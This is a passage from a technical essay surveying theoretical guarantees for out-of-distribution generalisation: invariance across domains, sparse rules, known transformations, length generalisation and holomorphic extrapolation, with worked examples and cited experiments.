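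Their main theorem considers E domains, each with its own correct labelling rule. It assumes that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between any two domains, a measure of how different they are, is at most α. For any estimated rule, the theorem limits the share of the E correct rules that are at least a small distance from it. With probability at least 1 − δ, this share is supposed to be no more than

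1 − (α + ln 2)/ln(E − 1) + √( ln(1/δ) / (2E) ),

provided that α is at most ln((E − 1)/2). A second theorem gives a similar bound for noisy labels.

The theorem cannot be right as stated. Its bound gets smaller as α grows, which Zheng and Teng interpret as a benefit of larger shifts. As a counterexample, suppose that 101 hospitals are identical and an estimate gives every patient the wrong diagnosis. The divergences are all zero, so they are below the largest permitted α, ln 50 (about 3.9). With this α, the theorem implies, at 95% confidence, that at most 12% of the correct rules differ from the estimate, when all of them do. The first part of the formula resembles Fano's inequality, which gives a lower limit on error, so the proof may have reversed the inequality.

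ERM does improve in the experiments, but a simpler explanation fits the results. In the regression experiment, the training domains differ in how noisy the input variables are, including the spurious one. The spurious variable's noise variances are 1, 2 and 3 with three domains, and run from 1 to 30 with 30 domains. The best pooled rule gives this variable a weight of 1/(1 + average noise variance), which falls from 0.33 to 0.06. Thirty identical domains with a noise variance of 15.5 would give the same weight, so ERM improves because the spurious variable becomes less informative, and the domains do not have to differ for this to happen.

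A similar explanation could apply to the coloured digits. Zheng and Teng kept the error rate of colour at 10% in one training domain and raised it from 20% to 50% in the other, and ERM's accuracy in the test domain rose from 28.3% to 49.5%. The change made the training domains more different, but it also raised the pooled error rate of colour from 15% to 30%, above shape's 25%. Training on two identical domains where colour is wrong 30% of the time would distinguish the two explanations, because the best pooled predictor would still use shape.

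IRM gained even more, from 15.2% to 57.4%. Its 15.2% on the standard training domains is far below the 66.9% that Arjovsky and colleagues reported, which illustrates how much IRM's results depend on implementation and settings.

### Which premises the training domains can test

Training data can show that a relation is not stable. Suppose colour agrees with the label in 80% of images in one training domain and 90% in another. With 25,000 images per domain, a statistical test would almost never miss that difference. If the rates were 80% and 80.5%, a test at the usual 5% level would miss the difference about 70% of the time, even though colour might completely fail to predict the label in the next domain. Passing the test therefore means only that no large difference was found between the training domains.

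The data can also show whether the domains vary enough to single out one predictor, at least within a simple class. If several sets of variables pass the test but give different predictions, the domains do not determine which set to use. For linear models, a learner can count the independent directions in which the domains vary, but it cannot tell how many spurious features there are if some of them have not varied.

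Peters and colleagues show that a researcher can split a single data set into artificial domains without losing the coverage guarantee, as long as the splitting variable is not an effect of the label. For example, splitting patients by year of birth keeps the guarantee, but splitting them by the treatment they later received can lose it. The illness influences the treatment, and that alone may make the relation between causes and illness differ between the groups.

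Inferring from the training domains that the relation holds at the fifth hospital requires a further assumption. Kamath and colleagues examine families of domains described by a continuous parameter, such as how often colour is wrong. If the inputs and labels take finitely many values and every probability is an analytic function of the parameter, then almost any two training domains are enough to identify the predictors that are invariant across the whole family. An analytic function is determined everywhere by its values on a small interval. If the probabilities are merely continuous, even infinitely many training domains may not be enough. For example, a scanner setting might have no effect on the images over the range that the training hospitals use but distort them beyond it. The relation between image and diagnosis would then be the same at every training hospital, and detecting that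 it fails outside that range would require data on diagnosed patients from a hospital there.

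## Guarantees from the structure of the rule being learned

Suppose that the right dose of a drug is a + b × weight, with the same a and b for every patient. If we know the exact doses for two adults of 60 and 80 kg, we can solve for a and b and find the dose for a child of 20 kg, although the data include no children. More generally, d noiseless cases determine a linear rule with d unknown coefficients everywhere, however small the region they come from, as long as they are in general position, meaning that no case's answer follows from the others.

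Noise makes the prediction less precise. If the adults' weights are spread evenly between 60 and 80 kg, the standard error of the fitted dose is about nine times as large at 20 kg as at 70 kg. But the standard error at 20 kg still shrinks like 1/√m, so enough adults give any desired accuracy for children, provided that the rule is linear.

Smoothness is a much weaker assumption than linearity. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, compare the function sin(x) with the polynomial

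x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − x⁷/5,040 + x⁹/362,880.

The sine and the polynomial differ by at most about 0.007 between −π and π, but at 3π the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 796. A guarantee outside the training region therefore needs a limit on the possible rules, strict enough that rules which agree inside the region also nearly agree outside it. In the two-worlds argument, such a limit would exclude one of the worlds.

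### Rules that use few features

One possible limit is that the right diagnosis depends on at most k of the n features in a patient's record. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, study learners that choose among such k-sparse rules. Let A be the set of features that the true rule f or the learned rule h uses. Their theorem covers every new domain in which the features in A have the same joint distribution as in training, even if all the other features change completely. Suppose that the number of training examples exceeds a constant times

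((d + k ln n)/ε) · ln(1/(δε)),

where d is the VC dimension of the rules available for any fixed choice of k features. With probability at least 1 − δ, every k-sparse rule that fits the examples perfectly then has an error of at most ε in all the domains covered for that rule.

The guarantee holds because whether h and f disagree about a patient depends only on the features in A. They therefore disagree equally often in the new domain and in training, and uniform convergence limits how often they disagree in training. The term k ln n accounts for the search for the right features. There are about 166 million ways to choose three features out of 1,000. With 1,000 candidate rules for each choice and 100,000 records, a rule with no training errors has a risk of at most 0.03%, with 95% confidence. A new kind of stamp does not raise the risk if neither rule uses it, although it can make the distance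 in the Ben-David bound as large as possible.

The condition must also hold for the features the learned rule uses. Suppose the lungs determine every diagnosis and no training hospital stamps its scans. The rule "follow the lungs, but reverse the answer if there is a stamp" fits the training data perfectly but misdiagnoses every patient at a hospital that stamps all its scans. A learner limited to one feature cannot learn this rule, but it could learn "ill if stamped" if every training hospital had stamped the scans of ill patients and no others. A new hospital can use unlabelled records to check whether the features h uses have changed, but nobody knows for certain which features f uses.

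If no rule is perfect, Aaronson and colleagues bound the error in the new domain by

(opt + λ)/r + ε.

Here opt is the lowest training error in the class and λ is the joint error from the Ben-David bound. The number r is a lower limit on the ratio of any group's frequency in training to its frequency in the new domain, where groups of inputs are defined only by the features in A. For one-feature rules on the coloured digits, opt is 15% and λ is 50%. Shape and colour indicate different labels in 32.5% of training images and 70% of test images, so r is 0.46. The bound is then about 140%, which is vacuous.

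Sparsity also depends on how we describe the inputs. The philosopher Nelson Goodman's riddle about the invented colour word "grue" is an example. Aaronson and colleagues define "grue" as green until a certain date and blue afterwards. Every emerald seen so far fits both "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are grue". The green rule is sparser because it ignores the date. But for people whose basic colour words were "grue" and its opposite "bleen", the green rule would be the one that needs the date.

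Aaronson and colleagues therefore assume that experience comes with certain distinguished features. They also extend their theorem to rules that depend on a few directions in the input space, so that rotating the axes makes no difference. The number of examples needed then grows in proportion to n instead of ln n. The extension does not solve Goodman's riddle, because replacing green with grue is not a linear change of axes.

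In an experiment with US census data, linear classifiers were trained on Californians to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then tested on Texans. A penalty controlled how many of the 711 input columns each classifier used. The accuracies give the two income groups equal weight.

| Columns used | Held-out Californians | Texans |
|---|---|---|
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 449 | 87.7% | 86.2% |
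| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

The classifiers with almost no penalty did much worse in Texas, and this was hard to predict from the Californian data. But choosing the penalty by accuracy on held-out Californians selects the middle row, which is only 0.6 points below the best result in Texas. Aaronson and colleagues call the result an association because they could not check the theorem's condition without knowing the true rule's features.

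### Domains related by known transformations

If a designer knows how domains can differ, they can build the new domains from the old data. For example, if scanners differ only in the angle at which they record an image, rotating the training scans by 30° produces a sample from a hospital whose scanner is turned by 30°.

Montasser, Shao and Abbe (2024), in *Transformation-Invariant Learning and Theoretical Guarantees for OOD Generalization*, analyse learners that receive a set of possible transformations. The learner chooses the predictor f that minimises

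max R̂(f∘T), over all transformations T in the set,

where f∘T transforms an input and then applies f. The risk of f in the transformed domain is the same as the risk of f∘T in the original one, so uniform convergence over all the combinations f∘T is enough. If these combinations have VC dimension v, then a number of examples of order (v + ln(1/δ))/ε² brings the worst risk over the transformed domains to within ε of the lowest that any predictor in the class achieves.

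Including transformations can add little to the gap. A million predictors and 360 rotations make 360 million combinations, which widens the gap for 100,000 records from 0.94 to 1.08 percentage points. A linear rule combined with a linear transformation is still a linear rule, so even an infinite set of linear transformations does not raise the VC dimension of linear rules.

Adding randomly rotated copies to the training data, a common practice, minimises the average error over angles, so the error at one angle can still be high, just as pooled training can leave one hospital with a high error. The guarantee for the min-max version holds only if the list of transformations includes the real difference between hospitals and none of them changes the right answer. Turning a 6 upside down, for example, makes it a 9. It is not possible to tell from the training error whether the list is complete.

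### From short inputs to long ones

Yang and colleagues replace random sampling with a sequence of growing finite regions that together cover every input. At level N, the learner sees the correct label of every input in the Nth region. It succeeds once its rule labels every input correctly, including those outside the region. Length generalisation is the standard example. Level N contains all strings of up to N symbols, and the learner must find a rule that holds for strings of any length.

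Whether some finite level is enough depends on what we may know when we name it. For a class of more than two rules on infinitely many inputs, the answers are:

| What the level may depend on | When a sufficient level exists |
|---|---|
| The true rule and the order of the regions | When the rules can be numbered 1, 2, 3, … |
| The order of the regions only | When the class is finite |
| The true rule only, or neither | Never |

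In the first case, the learner goes through the numbered list and returns the first rule that fits all the labels. Some input eventually contradicts each wrong rule listed before the true one. This method covers all rules that a computer program can express, but the learner may never know it has succeeded. Suppose the candidates are "nobody is ill" and, for each i, "only patient i is ill". If nobody is ill, a learner that tries "nobody" first is right from the start, yet no finite number of healthy patients rules out an ill one later. In the last case, an adversary can put the inputs on which two rules agree at the front of the sequence.

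Researchers have worked out how long the training strings need to be for some families of rules. A finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time and stores only its current state, which is one of q possible states. Yang and colleagues cite a result that strings of up to 2q − 2 symbols are enough to identify any rule that such an automaton can represent. For ten states, this means strings of up to 18 symbols, of which there are 524,286 if the alphabet has two symbols. For linear context-free grammars, no computable formula gives a sufficient length, because no algorithm can decide whether two such grammars describe the same strings.

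These bounds hold only for regions ordered by length. Yang and colleagues prove that for any infinite family of rules sorted by complexity, and any given growth rate, some other order makes the required level grow faster than that rate. A bound for training on short problems and testing on long ones therefore gives no guarantee for training on easy problems and testing on hard ones. Accepting a small error does not remove this dependence on the order. The results also assume noiseless labels for every input in a region, which no hospital could supply.

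### Functions that extend to complex numbers

Many quantities in physics and engineering are holomorphic functions of their inputs, meaning they extend smoothly to complex numbers. The values of such a function on a small interval determine it everywhere, but recovering it outside the interval from imperfect data can be impossible in practice. A polynomial of degree 10 that stays between −1 and 1 on the interval from −1 to 1 can reach about 7,600 at 1.5, so a tiny fitting error inside the interval can become enormous just outside it.

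Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026), in *Into the Danger Zone*, measure this danger with a constant Δ. They compare every pair of functions in the model class and take the largest ratio between the pair's greatest difference in the test region and its typical (root-mean-square) difference in training. For a fitted function f̂ and any other function g in the class,

test error of f̂ ≤ test error of g + Δ · (training error of g + training error of f̂),

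where the training errors are true errors on the training distribution. The proof compares f̂ with g, which is possible because both belong to the class. The bounds based on distance between domains add a fixed penalty that remains however well the model fits. Here the discrepancy multiplies the training error, so the test error can go to zero if the class contains good approximations and Δ grows slowly enough.

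Their main theorem applies this to functions of many inputs, each between −1 and 1 in training. A number bᵢ describes how rough the function is in input i. The function must extend to complex values around the training interval of each input. If the region for input i reaches a distance tᵢ beyond the interval, the function has to be holomorphic for every combination of distances that satisfies

b₁t₁ + b₂t₂ + … ≤ ε.

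The function can therefore extend far in the inputs where it is smooth. Suppose that input i may lie anywhere between −ωᵢ and ωᵢ in the test domain, and let zᵢ = ωᵢ + √(ωᵢ² − 1). If the bᵢ decrease fast enough and

b₁(z₁^(2/p − 1) − 1) + b₂(z₂^(2/p − 1) − 1) + … < ε

for some p between 0 and 1, then with high probability the error everywhere in the test range is at most of order (m/ln⁴ m)^(1 − 1/p), plus a term for noise. The distribution within that range does not matter. If later inputs have little influence, their range can even grow without limit.

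One of the paper's test functions has 32 inputs and becomes infinite when the first input reaches −3. If every input may go 10% beyond the training range, the theorem gives an error of order m^(−0.41), ignoring logarithms, so halving the error takes about five times as much data. At 20% beyond, the exponent is −0.15 and halving the error takes about 110 times as much. From about 34%, the theorem no longer guarantees convergence. In the experiments, fitted polynomials still converged at 60% and 80% beyond the range, so the condition is probably stricter than necessary, at least for this function.

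Noise limits the guarantee more than in the linear example. If every label may be off by up to χ, the error bound cannot reach zero however large the sample. For p = ½, the smallest error it can guarantee is of order χ^(2/3). Ignoring constants, the bound therefore allows prediction errors of about 0.01 when labels may be off by up to 0.001.

The learner does not need ε or the bᵢ, but it needs the test range, because the model class depends on it. The theorem covers neural networks only if their hidden weights come from a discrete set that makes the networks behave like polynomials. It does not cover yes-or-no diagnoses, because a rule that jumps from "healthy" to "ill" is not holomorphic, although a smooth risk score might be.

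### Structure that the training data cannot confirm

The sine and its polynomial are both holomorphic everywhere, so this kind of smoothness does not decide between them. Suppose that a statistician knows that one of the two produced the data and only has to say which. Aguilar and colleagues prove that, for at least one of the two functions, any method gives the right answer with probability at most

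Φ(√m · η / (2σ)).

Here η is the typical difference between the functions in the training region, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For fixed inputs, the two functions predict normal distributions with the same spread and different centres, and comparing likelihoods is the best possible test. The limit therefore also applies to validation on held-out data from the same region.

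For the sine and its polynomial, η is 0.0016. If σ is 0.5, the limit is 56% with 10,000 observations and 95% with a million. The paper calls the right extension unidentifiable from one training region. That is true of rules that agree exactly in the region, but it is too strong for this pair, which enough data would separate.

Training on the middle of the available region and validating at its edge can help a learner choose features that extrapolate. Aguilar and colleagues chose among four sets of features for data from a sine function. Ordinary cross-validation selected the right set in 81% of 300 trials, and validation on a strip just beyond the training region selected it in all of them. This resembles holding out a whole hospital and has a similar limit, since success on the strip does not rule out a change in the pattern further away.

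In their account, the choice of how to transform the inputs and labels, together with the model class, determines the extension. If the true rule has exactly the chosen form everywhere and is the only rule in the class that fits the training data, the error is zero in every domain. For the sine, a linear combination of sin(x) and cos(x) is such a form, and two noiseless observations are enough to identify it. The table shows errors relative to the average size of the function.

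| Model fitted to the sine | Error from −π to π | Error from π to 3π |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, input x | 0.3% | 155.9% |
| Sparse polynomial | 0.0% | over 9,999% |
| Same network, inputs sin(x) and cos(x) | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Linear fit, inputs sin(x) and cos(x) | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Training error is no reason to prefer the models in the last two rows to those in the first two. If the polynomial were the true function, the models in the last two rows would have an error of 99.8% outside the training region. In another experiment, features with a frequency 10% too low gave a training error of 0.004, lower than the 0.008 from the correct features, but their error outside the region was about 30 times as large.

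Every extrapolation needs some such commitment, and the guarantees based on random sampling, closeness and invariance also rest on premises that the training data cannot fully confirm. Some commitments are more credible than others because they have support from outside the data set. Kepler's third law, for example, relates a planet's orbital period to its distance from its star and the star's mass. Aguilar and colleagues fitted a linear rule to the logarithms of these quantities for 1,881 planets close to their stars. It predicted the periods of 481 more distant planets with an error of 3.8%, compared with 79.0% for a neural network using the original quantities and 60.9% for a network using the logarithms. The right features were therefore not enough without a suitable model class.

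Their medical example is harder to interpret. They trained a network to find tumours in tissue images from three hospitals that stain their samples differently. The probability that it scored a random tumour image higher than a random normal one was 99.8% for the training hospitals and 75.4% for an unseen hospital. Correcting the colours with a physical model of how dyes absorb light raised the second figure to 98.4%. But simply standardising the colours of each image raised it to 98.7%, so the improvement does not depend on the physics being right. Using either correction means assuming that the colour differences it removes are irrelevant.

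### What trained networks prefer

Ordinary networks also favour some functions over others in ways that nobody chose explicitly, and these biases suit some problems better than others. Adcock and colleagues trained such networks on standard engineering formulas without using information about the test range. For a model of an electronic circuit, ten times as much data reduced the error by about 60% within the training range and by about 35% when the test range was 30% wider. Ordinary training therefore found useful extensions of smooth functions, although the theorem does not cover these networks.

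For periodic rules, by contrast, Aguilar and colleagues found that generalisation depended on the position code. They trained three types of sequence model on labels that repeated with a fixed period, then tested them on later positions. When the position code had exactly the right period, the average error was at most about 0.2%. Seven alternatives, including codes whose period the network could learn, gave errors between about 5.5% and 99%, compared with 99.6% for guessing. Some of these networks could express the right rule, but gradient descent did not reliably find it. Training also favours the wrong rule when a shortcut is easier to learn.

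Pretraining can give a model a better preference. TimesFM, a forecasting model pretrained on many time series, continued the sine with an error of 8.9% without further training. When given values of the polynomial instead, it again forecast something close to a sine, with an error of 99.8% relative to the polynomial.
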